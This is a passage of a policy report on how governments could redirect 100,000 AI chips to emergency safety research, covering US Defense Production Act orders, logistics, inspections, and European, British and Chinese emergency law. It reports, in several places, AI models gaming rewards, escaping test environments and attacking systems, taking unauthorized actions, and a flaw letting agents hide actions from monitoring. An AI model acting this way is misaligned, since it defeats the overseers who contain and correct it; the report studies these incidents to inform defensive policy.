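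The warning matters because the owner of the chips may not control the jobs running on them. A customer that rents whole servers usually runs its own scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. Oracle, for example, could cut OpenAI off from the servers, but only OpenAI could save its work beforehand.

| Site | Who would receive orders | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, the building's operator and OpenAI | Three companies have to coordinate |
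| Colossus 1 | xAI for the chips, Anthropic for a model | The order takes chips from a developer whose help it needs |
| A Google data center | Google for nearly everything | Google might have to accept rated orders only up to the amount it already rents out |

Colossus 1 is the most awkward case because Anthropic rents the whole site. An order there could take computing power from Anthropic's safety research as well as its products, so officials might get more safety research by taking chips from somewhere else.

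### Clearing the chips

Interrupting a training run destroys little work. Developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the model and the state of its training, so that they can restart after a failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was gaming its rewards, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. If a run on 50,000 chips saved a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop would waste at most 50,000 chip-hours, or $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which is far less than the 90-day delay would cost the developer.

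Customers who use the chips to run a website or a hospital system need more care. The provider can move them to another site if it has room, but small customers may need several days to adjust their software. The provider also has to erase the previous customers' data before anyone else uses the machines.

### Chips for training and chips for agents

A large training experiment needs thousands of chips on one very fast network, because the chips exchange results at every step. Agents don't need such a large network, because each copy of a model needs only enough connected chips to hold its weights. Officials could therefore spread agents across several older sites and keep the best-connected building for long experiments.

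A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has a terabyte of weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 H100s, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. The 100,000 chips in the running example could hold 6,250 copies. At ten agents per chip, 160 agents would share each copy. That is plausible for short tasks but harder for long ones, since every agent's history also takes up memory. B300s have 288 gigabytes each, so one eight-chip server would hold the same model comfortably.

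The make of chip also matters, because software written for Nvidia's chips may need substantial changes before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's. If the government reserved 100,000 chips of a make the chosen developer had never used, many of them could sit idle for weeks.

### Clusters abroad

Commerce's rules on rated orders apply to transactions in the United States and its territories, so they would largely not cover a cluster in Norway, even if an American company owned it. The company could still volunteer the chips. The removal of model weights from the export control list in November 2026 would make it easier to send a model there, but Norway might object to hosting a suspect model.

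Foreign chips would probably help more by serving displaced customers than by running the safety work itself. A provider could move those customers to its sites abroad and leave its American machines to the safety program, which would keep the weights and experiments under American jurisdiction.

### Weights, software, data and people

Copying a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes, but protecting the copy is harder. Since April, Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold its weights and has set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Sending the weights to another company's building would weaken that protection during a crisis. It would usually be safer to leave the agents on the developer's own chips and use the reserved chips for experiments on open models, or to reserve chips that the developer already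 rents.

Some of the most useful research also depends on private records. After the July incidents, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training exercises in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. An outside team couldn't have run this experiment even with 100,000 chips, because only Anthropic knew which of its exercises were flawed.

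Agents with hacking skills also need monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run a model) that the company monitors. If a fifth of the reserved chips ran agents, they would use 43.2 million chip-hours and the monitoring would take another 8.6 million. OpenAI also expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so a safety program would need experts on call day and night.

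Security clearances could exclude many of those experts. The government generally clears only citizens, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that some of the people who created and maintain Anthropic's Mythos-class models are foreign nationals. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, mentions informal estimates that 30% to 70% of Anthropic's employees are foreign. At those rates, if 200 people knew a model well enough to help, a citizens-only rule could exclude 60 to 140 of them. Keeping most of the program unclassified or writing an exemption before the emergency would avoid this.

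### What a company could hold back

Companies don't always comply with informal requests from officials. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, in an article reposted by Low (2026), reported that the White House first gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't, and the government then issued the export control directive. The company obeyed the directive within hours but left its other models running, according to its statement in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

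A research order would require the company's help for weeks, which would give a reluctant company many chances to delay. It could supply 100,000 chips scattered across a dozen sites, assign its least experienced engineers, or send incident logs without the notes needed to read them. It could also insist on a security review for each government researcher. Officials would find these reviews hard to challenge because a careful company would want them too.

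Officials can reduce the delay by ordering things they can check, such as 10,000 chips on one network by day 4 or the complete logs of an incident by day 2. They can't order a developer to be enthusiastic, so much would still depend on how seriously it took the danger.

### The pauses of 2026

The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show how long such a change takes when a company wants to make it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

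On August 18, many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety and alignment work first in line. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted on August 28, more than five weeks after the company began restricting Astra. Some smaller runs were still on hold.

OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates that incident to September 2. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the suspension lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, which suggests it began on September 20.

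| Pause | What stopped | How long | Where staff and compute went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training exercises | About a month | Teams tested and repaired the exercises |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run | Partly to safety tests, but mostly to other models after August 7 |
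| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training | Staff built new monitoring; compute unknown |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Agents tested the new defenses; source of compute unclear |

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers to security and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the move alongside the summer pauses, but Anthropic dates it to early April, before the July incidents. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Even a company acting voluntarily therefore needed about two months for a large security effort, which would take up most of a 90-day order.

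It is much less certain that freed compute went to safety research. OpenAI's safety tests in July ran on chips that had never left Astra, and growth in work on other models offset most of the August cut. Anthropic's account of its summer pause includes no chip figures.

The September pause is the most promising case. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes this testing as "high-compute", so it may well have run on some of the paused chips, though the company doesn't say so in its summary. The work was also mainly containment. Finding flaws in a restricted environment is useful safety work with a clear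 result, and it is much easier to start at short notice than research on why a model tries to escape.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A power meter can show that the reserved chips are busy. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full load would use about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. But the meter would read the same whether the chips were being used for a safety experiment or a new product. Barnett and Scher list how to monitor known compute during a halt as an open research question, and redirection is harder to monitor because the chips are supposed to be running.

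Officials would therefore need a register of jobs. Before each job starts, the company would record its purpose, code, model, data and number of chips. Inspectors would then pick chip-hours at random, find the job that used them and compare it with the register. They should sample chip-hours rather than jobs, since one large hidden training run could matter more than a thousand small tests. The chance of finding at least one misused chip-hour is

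1 − (1 − share misused)ⁿ

where n is the number of chip-hours inspected. If the company misused 5% of the reservation, 60 inspections would have a 95% chance of finding a case. If it misused 1%, inspectors would need 299. This assumes that an inspector recognizes capability work on sight, which is optimistic when a company can describe the same experiment either way. Inspectors could also repeat a short stretch of a training job from its checkpoint to see whether the recorded code really produced the result.

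The company logs that an inspector relies on could be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified this.

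A company could also comply with the order on the reserved chips while cutting safety work on its other chips. Anthropic's existing safety work might use about 30,000 H100s, on the rough estimate given earlier. If the company moved all of that work onto the 100,000 reserved chips and used the freed chips for capability research, the order would add only 70,000 chips of safety work. To catch this, officials need to know how much safety work the company was doing before the order and keep checking the rest of its compute.

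Employees would probably notice such a switch first, and one engineer who knows what a job is for may be more useful than several hundred random inspections. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government AI project give technical staff a protected channel for safety concerns, with a representative who speaks for them so they can stay anonymous. She wants the channel to resolve disputes as well as record them. Commerce could offer the same channel to a developer's staff.

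### Whether a government needs the laboratories' staff

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, posted in June 2026 after the Fable 5 directive, that the government "cannot nationalize these companies and then proceed to run them effectively". He listed this as a constraint on the government without arguing for it. He had given his reasons in a March column for The Free Press, which TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarizes. They were that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars and that governments have usually failed to scale up advanced software projects. In the June post, he added that the directive made it harder for the companies to recruit foreigners, who are a significant share of their best staff.

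Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, replied that automated researchers would make the laboratories' staff unnecessary. If he is right, Cowen's point about pay is much weaker, because a government with the weights, the chips and a few good engineers could continue the work even if everyone else resigned. The DPA's ban on drafting workers would also hardly matter.

Cowen's argument was stronger in 2026, because agents still needed people to choose their questions and judge their answers. The pauses also support his view, since both companies needed their own experts to decide which jobs were safe to restart. Curran's prediction could still come true within a few years as agents take over more of this work.

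Even then, an emergency would be a bad time to replace staff with models. If the crisis began with models deceiving their developers, using more copies of those models in place of the people who know them would remove the best check on the research. But Cowen's objection is also weaker against redirection than against nationalization, because a 90-day order can leave the laboratory's managers and staff in place.

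### An estimated timetable for 100,000 chips

The timetable below is an estimate. It assumes that officials wrote the legal determination, allocation plan and first contracts beforehand, that the companies cooperate, and that no court intervenes.

| Day | What happens | Chips doing safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commerce signs and serves the orders; the companies answer within six hours; developers save checkpoints | 0 |
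| 2–3 | The provider moves customers and erases old data; the developer hands over incident logs | 0 |
| 4–7 | Engineers seal off the network and test it; the first small experiments run on open models | 10,000 |
| 8–14 | The developer sets up a model and its monitoring; the first agents start work; inspections begin | 30,000 |
| 15–28 | Agents attack the containment while researchers drop weak experiments and expand good ones | 60,000 |
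| 29–83 | Long experiments run at full scale, and officials divide the chips again every week or two | 100,000 |
| 84–90 | Researchers save their results, and the provider gradually returns the chips | 50,000 on average |

On this schedule, the program would get about 167 million of its 216 million chip-hours, or 77%. The other 49 million would be worth $99 million at $2 each, although the provider could rent out some of the waiting chips.

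The total depends most on how long it takes to secure the site. If only 10,000 chips could run until day 39, roughly the time OpenAI needed before restarting its largest run, the program would get 123 million chip-hours. If the provider already had a sealed and tested site, with half the chips starting on day 4 and the rest on day 8, the program would get 196 million.

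## Comparable emergency powers in Europe, the United Kingdom and China

American orders mostly don't apply abroad, so a safety program that needed chips in Frankfurt or London would depend on European or British law. Another government might also want its own program if one of its companies had built the dangerous model, or if it didn't trust the United States to handle the problem. The European Union can order chips but probably not computing time. Britain and China can requisition a whole data center, though neither wrote its law for AI safety.

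### Chips under the EU Chips Act

The European Union adopted the Chips Act in 2023, after the pandemic showed how easily Europe could run short of semiconductors. The Act's emergency powers apply only during a "crisis stage". The European Commission, the EU's executive, must first find that a chip shortage is stopping critical sectors from getting or repairing essential products. It then proposes a crisis stage to the Council, where ministers from the member states can activate it by qualified majority for up to 12 months, and can extend it.

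An escaped AI model wouldn't meet this test. If the model shut down chip factories, the resulting shortage might meet it, but the Commission could then use its powers only to address the shortage.

During the crisis stage, the Commission can issue a priority-rated order, which resembles a rated order under the DPA. The company must put it ahead of all its other obligations, receives a fair price and isn't liable to customers whose orders are delayed as a result. But the order can cover only chips and the materials needed to make them. It also binds only certain factories with a special EU status, companies that accepted the possibility of such orders when they took public money, and companies that have received a similar order from a foreign government. The Commission must hear from the company first and can't impose an unreasonable economic burden on it.

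So the Commission could order 100,000 new chips but not 216 million chip-hours on existing ones. Even the new chips probably wouldn't be AI chips. The Commission acknowledges in *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), its proposal to replace the 2023 law, that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for AI chips.

The penalties are much heavier than the DPA's $10,000 fine, but they don't include prison. A company that fails to prioritize an order, deliberately or through gross negligence, can owe up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. For a company with annual sales of €10 billion, that is up to about €410,000 a day, or €26 million over the roughly 64 working days in a 90-day order. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.

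The 2026 proposal would let the Commission request information from individual companies as soon as it receives an alert, rather than waiting for the crisis stage. The Commission plans to publish crisis procedures by mid-2027. It plans to address the shortage of European AI chips with a new factory, which might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033.

### Goods and services under IMERA

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), or IMERA, looks more promising because, according to EUR-Lex's *EU internal market emergency measures*, it covers services as well as goods. It has applied since May 29, 2026, according to the trade association Eurovent. The Council activates an emergency mode for up to six months at a time, and the Commission must then separately activate the measures it wants to use.

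However, IMERA, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/2747, gives the Commission less power over companies than the Chips Act does. The Commission can send a priority-rated request, but a company can decline it. The regulation allows fines only if a company breaks a request it "expressly accepted". The law firm Houthoff also describes these as requests to produce or supply goods, which suggests they don't cover services. The original proposal, the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)459* (2022), left semiconductors to the Chips Act.

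Neither law therefore seems to cover computing time. But some of IMERA's information requests are compulsory, so the Commission might at least find out which suppliers have AI servers in stock.

### Restricting a model under the AI Act

The EU can more easily take a model off the market than redirect the chips that run it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Developers that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

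A developer might do a lot of safety work to get its model back on sale, much as Anthropic spent two weeks working with the Commerce Department after the Fable 5 directive. But the Commission couldn't decide how many chips the developer used or which experiments it ran. The AI Act mainly covers models placed on the European market, so it would be of little use against an unreleased model running in Texas.

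National governments have stronger emergency powers than the European Commission. France's defense code, for example, lets the government requisition goods and services by decree when a threat endangers activities essential to the life of the nation. If an AI emergency required computing time in Europe, an order to provide it would more likely come from a national government than from the Commission.

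### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

The UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* gives ministers some of the broadest emergency powers in any democracy, but only for a short time. They can make emergency regulations when three conditions are met:

- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
- New rules are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it.
- The need for those rules is urgent.

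An emergency means a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of health services, communications, or supplies of money and energy. The cause can lie inside or outside the United Kingdom. AI agents that were shutting down hospitals would clearly qualify. A laboratory's discovery that its models behave deceptively probably wouldn't qualify unless ministers could explain what disaster was about to happen.

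The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. They can provide for the "requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)" and suspend or change existing laws. Ministers could use them to take over a data center or to require its owner to run safety experiments.

They could perhaps also order AI researchers to work, which the DPA doesn't allow. The Act lets regulations require a person to perform a function and rules out only compulsory military service. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits forced labor but exempts service required in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. The regulations can't ban strikes, though, so researchers who objected could stop work collectively. Anyone who disobeyed the regulations would face at most three months in prison or a fine.

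Human rights law limits the government's option of paying nothing. Ministers have to declare that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property and normally requires compensation when a state takes it. The regulations can't change the Human Rights Act, and a court can strike them down for violating it. A cloud provider that lost 100,000 chips without payment would have a good case for challenging them.

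Parliament also controls the regulations closely. Ministers must present them as soon as is reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If ministers presented them on the first day and Parliament refused approval, the safety program would have used at most 16.8 million of its 216 million chip-hours by the time they lapsed. Approved regulations still expire after 30 days. A 90-day order would therefore need three sets of regulations, each approved by both Houses, and either House could end the program by withholding its consent.

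No British government is known to have used these powers. In a review of the Act, the UK government (2022) describes them as a way to make temporary laws quickly in the most serious emergencies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied instead on existing public health law and a new Coronavirus Act. A compute order would therefore be the first known use of the powers, and no court has interpreted the Act for this purpose. If a delay of a few days were acceptable, ministers might prefer to ask Parliament for a new law, as they did in 2020.

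### China's National Defense Mobilization Law

China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026, and the new version took effect on October 1. The official text in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (People's Daily, 2026) allows mobilization when there is a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". The legislature's Standing Committee decides whether to mobilize all or part of the country, and the president issues the order. If the threat is direct and demands an immediate response, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can act without waiting for the Standing Committee's decision, reporting to it at the same time.

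The formal procedure may matter less than who controls it. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, argues that the revision of China's defence mobilisation law effectively removes state bodies from the decision and strengthens the direct control of the Communist Party and Xi Jinping.

The National People's Congress' April draft revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), would let any government at county level or above requisition civilian facilities, equipment and sites once mobilization has begun and official stockpiles can't meet the need in time. Officials would have to give the owner a receipt and return the property after use. Only things like household necessities, homes, and the essential supplies of nurseries and care institutions would be exempt. A county government could therefore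 take over a data center if the military asked for it.

The adopted law goes further than the April draft, which had a chapter on requisition (taking the use of property). The final chapter title adds expropriation (taking ownership). The Domino Theory article *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, as saying that the new term implies broader control over civilian companies and their assets. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) provides for fair compensation, but only for direct economic losses. An AI developer probably couldn't recover the cost of a delayed model, which is also true in the United States.

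The draft's requisition provisions don't clearly cover model weights, because the draft describes civilian resources as physical things. Another article may cover them. Under it, companies that supply technology, data and software to organizations doing military research or production must meet those organizations' needs first. That would help with research to make a military model more reliable, but not necessarily with research on a chatbot.

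The draft also requires most men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform "national defense service", and removes the age limits for people with special expertise, so China could conscript AI researchers as well as take chips. But the service must support military operations, relieve war damage or help keep order, so a civilian research program would need a connection to one of those purposes.

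These powers apply only if a threat justifies defense mobilization. An accident at a Chinese AI company might not, although the term "development interests" is vague enough to cover many situations. Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, told a US congressional commission that the system also responds to emergencies other than war and lets officials requisition private as well as public resources. China's Emergency Response Law separately allows local governments to requisition equipment and premises after accidents and disasters. That law would probably fit better if escaped agents had attacked Chinese hospitals.

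Beijing may not need either law. The state owns the main telecommunications companies, which are also large cloud providers, and private technology companies depend on official approval for much of what they do. The government can also steer investment. The current five-year plan, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. According to 王 and 邢's *网络安全法完成修改* (2025), the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to building computing infrastructure and strengthening AI safety supervision. Neither document gives the government the power to assign chips, but a company would find it hard to refuse an informal request for 100,000 of them.

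### How the laws compare

| Law | Trigger | Reach over compute | Payment | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | A program that promotes the national defense | Computing time, chips and probably released models | Regular price for rated orders; unclear for allocation | While Title I is in force | Federal courts |
| EU Chips Act | A Council vote on a severe chip shortage | New chips only | Fair price | Up to 12 months, renewable | EU courts |
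| IMERA | A Council vote on a crisis in the EU's internal market | Probably goods only, with the company's consent | The company can decline a bad offer | Up to six months, renewable | EU courts |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | An actual or imminent emergency | Data centers, chips and perhaps researchers | Optional under the Act, but usually required by human rights law | 30 days, renewable | Parliament within seven days, and the courts |
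| China's mobilization law | A threat to sovereignty, security or development interests | Data centers, chips and some researchers | Direct losses | Until the threat ends | Little independent review |

The DPA is the best of these laws for research meant to prevent an emergency, at least outside China, because officials can use it before anything has gone wrong. British ministers would have to wait until a disaster was close, but could then do more than an American president. The 30-day limit on the British powers is awkward for long experiments, since researchers might hesitate to start a six-week training run that Parliament could end halfway through.

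Chinese companies would have the least protection from a badly chosen order. Under the April draft, officials could be disciplined for failing to return or pay for requisitioned property. But the draft also provides for suspending lawsuits and compensation claims if mobilization prevents them from going ahead normally. A company might have to wait until the emergency was over to complain, and by then the computing time would be gone.

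### Compute abroad and American-owned compute

None of these governments can send officials into a data center in another country. They can pressure a company through its local staff and assets, but how much this achieves depends on who controls the machines. For example, Google DeepMind is based in London, so British ministers could order its researchers to study a dangerous model. But if the model ran in an American data center, Google's managers in California could cut off the researchers' access.

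The Civil Contingencies Act applies to property in Britain regardless of who owns it, so ministers could requisition American-owned chips there, such as those in a Microsoft data center. They would have no American model to run on the chips unless a copy of the weights was already in the data center. They would also risk a serious dispute with the United States, which has most of the expertise they would need.

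In 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch suspended the order in November, about seven weeks after issuing it. The United States could do even more damage to a European government that seized an American-owned data center, because Europe buys its AI chips from American companies.

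The EU has rules for conflicting government orders for chips, but not for computing time. If a foreign government places a priority order with a semiconductor company established in the EU, the company must tell the Commission or risk a fine of up to €150,000. If the foreign order would seriously harm a critical sector, the Commission can issue its own priority order. An American rated order for chips from a European factory could therefore lead to a competing European order, and the company would have to choose which to follow.

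Amazon and Microsoft offer cloud computing in China through local operators, so they have less control over these services than their branding might suggest. Foreign owners would have little chance of resisting a requisition. In *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, Kwiatkowski advises foreign companies to reduce their exposure before a mobilization order and notes that Russia put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management" in 2023.

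China has less control over the chips its companies rent abroad. It could tell a Chinese developer to run safety experiments in a Malaysian data center, but the data center's owner could end the contract. The US Commerce Department might end the rental first by refusing authorization under its November 2026 export rule. If China wanted the chips for research on a model that also threatened the United States, the quickest solution would be for Commerce to approve the rental.

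## Private compute committed in advance

A government has less need to compel a company that agreed to help before the crisis began. An advance agreement can also cover things that American officials would struggle to order, such as access to an unreleased model or its developers' time. Some of these arrangements are enforceable contracts, while others are public promises that a company can quietly drop.

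### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Competitors who jointly decide what to stop producing risk breaking antitrust law. Laboratories that only shared safety results would probably not violate it, but agreeing to pause training or withhold chips from customers would be riskier. Section 708 of the DPA lets the government approve such cooperation as a voluntary agreement, which gives participants a defense against antitrust claims.

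The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out the procedure:

- The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. He can leave the next steps to an official in a Senate-confirmed post.
- At least ten days before approaching companies, the official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law. The attorney general must approve the talks.
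- The official chairs meetings with the companies, which antitrust officials also attend. The government gives seven days' public notice of each meeting and keeps a full transcript.
- The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose.

An agreement lasts five years and can be renewed. If an event has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure, the president can waive the ten-day consultation by personally determining that a particular agreement is necessary. An attack by AI agents on power companies might qualify, but a worrying laboratory result wouldn't.

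Even in the pandemic, this procedure took months. President Trump delegated the power on March 27, 2020, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency's agreement with medical suppliers took effect on August 17. A 90-day program that began on the day of the delegation would have ended in June. In the meantime, the Justice Department issued letters within days telling some medical distributors that it didn't intend to sue them for cooperating. Laboratories could ask for similar letters, though these don't stop private lawsuits.

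The Pentagon also needed a long time to prepare its latest use of section 708, for munitions. Michael Cadenazzi, the official responsible, had worked on the idea for nine months before Trump made the required finding on June 11, 2026. *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes him as saying it would let companies "work together, essentially collude". The finding (Federal Register, 2026) relies on production problems that "may impair" the supply of weapons. A president could probably make a similar finding about AI without waiting for an attack.

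An agreement could outlast the government's power to issue compulsory orders, because section 708 never lapses. But the section that defines "national defense" isn't among the permanent ones listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). If the rest of the Act lapsed, a company's opponents could dispute the term's meaning. That would be awkward but probably wouldn't end an agreement the government had already approved.

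### A compute pool for safety work

Section 708 can cover physical capacity as well as information. The FTC gives the example of companies agreeing to make ships and facilities available to the Defense Department in a military emergency.

Suppose the five best-equipped developers each pledged 1% of their compute. At the end of 2025 they probably used a little less than half of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, so the pool would hold just under 100,000. OpenAI would supply about 17,000 of them. The agreement could also require members to:

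- give the other members' researchers access to an affected model on its developer's own machines;
- share incident logs and the results of failed experiments;
- pause specified kinds of training for up to 90 days.

The pause is the part that most needs antitrust protection, and the agreement would have to describe it precisely. A company claiming the defense must prove that its action fell within the agreement's scope, so a vague promise to cooperate on safety would protect very little. The government must also have actively supervised the agreement. The defense fails if the other side shows that a company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law, for example by using the pause to keep out a new competitor.

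Section 708 also gives companies a defense against some breach-of-contract claims. A cloud provider could use it if it displaced customers mainly because of emergency work under the agreement, although it would still have to limit their losses. This would make it much easier for a provider to promise chips it had already rented out.

However, section 708 doesn't require anyone to join or stay. The government would need a separate contract to make the 1% pledge binding.

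### Call-up contracts

Under a call-up contract, the state pays or otherwise rewards a private owner in advance for capacity it may call on in an emergency. The Pentagon has such contracts with airlines through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Joining is voluntary, but Reed Smith's *What is CRAF* explains that the military can compel the airlines under contract to supply their aircraft.

According to the U.S. Air Force's 2014 fact sheet *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, an airline joining the fleet's international segment must pledge at least 30% of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15% of its suitable cargo aircraft, with four crews for each aircraft. In return, it can compete for the Pentagon's peacetime business. The military inspects the airline before giving it a contract and keeps checking it afterward.

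The head of US Transportation Command can activate the fleet in three stages, with the defense secretary's approval. Stage I is for smaller regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war and Stage III for national mobilization. Airlines have 24 to 48 hours to get an aircraft ready after receiving a mission. They still operate the aircraft, but the military decides where it goes.

Flying's *Pentagon Orders U.S. Airlines to Assist With Afghanistan Efforts* counts three activations of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet: for the Gulf War of 1990–91, the Iraq War and the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021. For the evacuation, the Pentagon called up 18 aircraft from six airlines on August 22, and they began flying missions the next day, according to Host's *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions*.

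A compute version could also have three stages. The figures below are illustrative, with each stage lasting 90 days and each chip-hour costing $2.

| Stage | Emergency | Chips | Notice | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | A contained incident that needs urgent study | 10,000 | 24 hours | 21.6 million | $43 million |
| II | A model has escaped or attacked outside systems | 50,000 | 48 hours | 108 million | $216 million |
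| III | Several developers' models have the same dangerous fault | 100,000 | 72 hours | 216 million | $432 million |

Besides the rent, the government would have to give providers a reason to commit their chips in advance, such as a retainer. Renting 100,000 chips for a full year would cost about $1.75 billion, so a 5% retainer would come to about $88 million a year. The government already has a similar arrangement with shipowners in its Maritime Security Program, which pays them roughly $5 million a year for each ship.

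The government could instead copy the airline scheme and accept bids for federal cloud contracts only from companies that pledged chips. In 2022, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud work worth up to $9 billion. But this incentive may be weaker for cloud companies, because the largest could manage without federal contracts, while some charter airlines depend heavily on military flights. Even the airline fleet has shrunk, from 553 aircraft in 2014 to 450 in August 2021, according to a newer edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*.

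The contract should pay for regular drills in which the provider clears some chips, seals off their network and runs a test experiment. In the timetable estimated earlier, a site that was already sealed and tested delivered 196 million chip-hours instead of 167 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra 29 million would be worth $58 million, or about two-thirds of a year's retainer.

The government would need contracts with developers as well as cloud providers. Unlike an aircraft, which comes with its crew, a cloud provider's chips don't come with a frontier model or anyone who understands it. In its contract, a developer could promise access to its unreleased models and the help of a certain number of researchers and engineers.

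### The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium

The White House, the Energy Department and IBM set up a volunteer version of this in about a week. On March 22, 2020, they announced a consortium that would give researchers free supercomputer time to study COVID-19. The founding members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, MIT, NASA and several national laboratories. Together, their machines could perform about 330 quadrillion calculations a second (330 petaflops).

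The consortium eventually had 43 members, whose machines had a combined capacity of about 600 petaflops and included some 50,000 graphics chips. COVID-19 projects used only part of that capacity. By comparison, 100,000 H100s could do at least five times as many calculations per second at the high precision normally used for such figures.

Researchers applied through a single website. Experts reviewed each proposal and matched the good ones with suitable machines, usually within days, whereas a normal application for supercomputer time can take months. More than 100 projects received time. A safety program could use the same system to give outside researchers some of the reserved chips, as long as their experiments didn't need a secret model.

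The projects' achievements are harder to assess. Many projects screened possible drugs or modeled the virus's proteins. A team at Duke University simulated the airflow through a device for sharing one ventilator between two patients. The consortium's work led to many scientific papers, but it is hard to identify an approved drug or vaccine that came from it. The computing time may still have been useful, because a promising compound needs years of laboratory work and trials. Safety research has a similar gap between a method that works in an experiment and one that a developer adopts.

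The consortium shows that companies and government laboratories can organize shared computing quickly when they want to. But members chose how much to give, and they didn't have to shut down a profitable product or delay a model while a rival kept developing its own.

### Conditions on land, power and public money

The government has more bargaining power when a company wants something from it. In January 2025, President Biden ordered federal agencies to lease land for AI data centers and to require, among other conditions, that the companies buy some American-made chips. Trump revoked the order that July, but his administration continued to offer federal sites, including land at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

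A lease could require the tenant to supply up to 10% of the site's chips for 90 days in an AI emergency, at the market price. On a campus the size of Stargate Abilene, 10% would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The government could attach the same condition to a loan or a guaranteed supply of electricity. Similarly, some chip factories in the European Union accepted that they might be given priority orders when they took public money.

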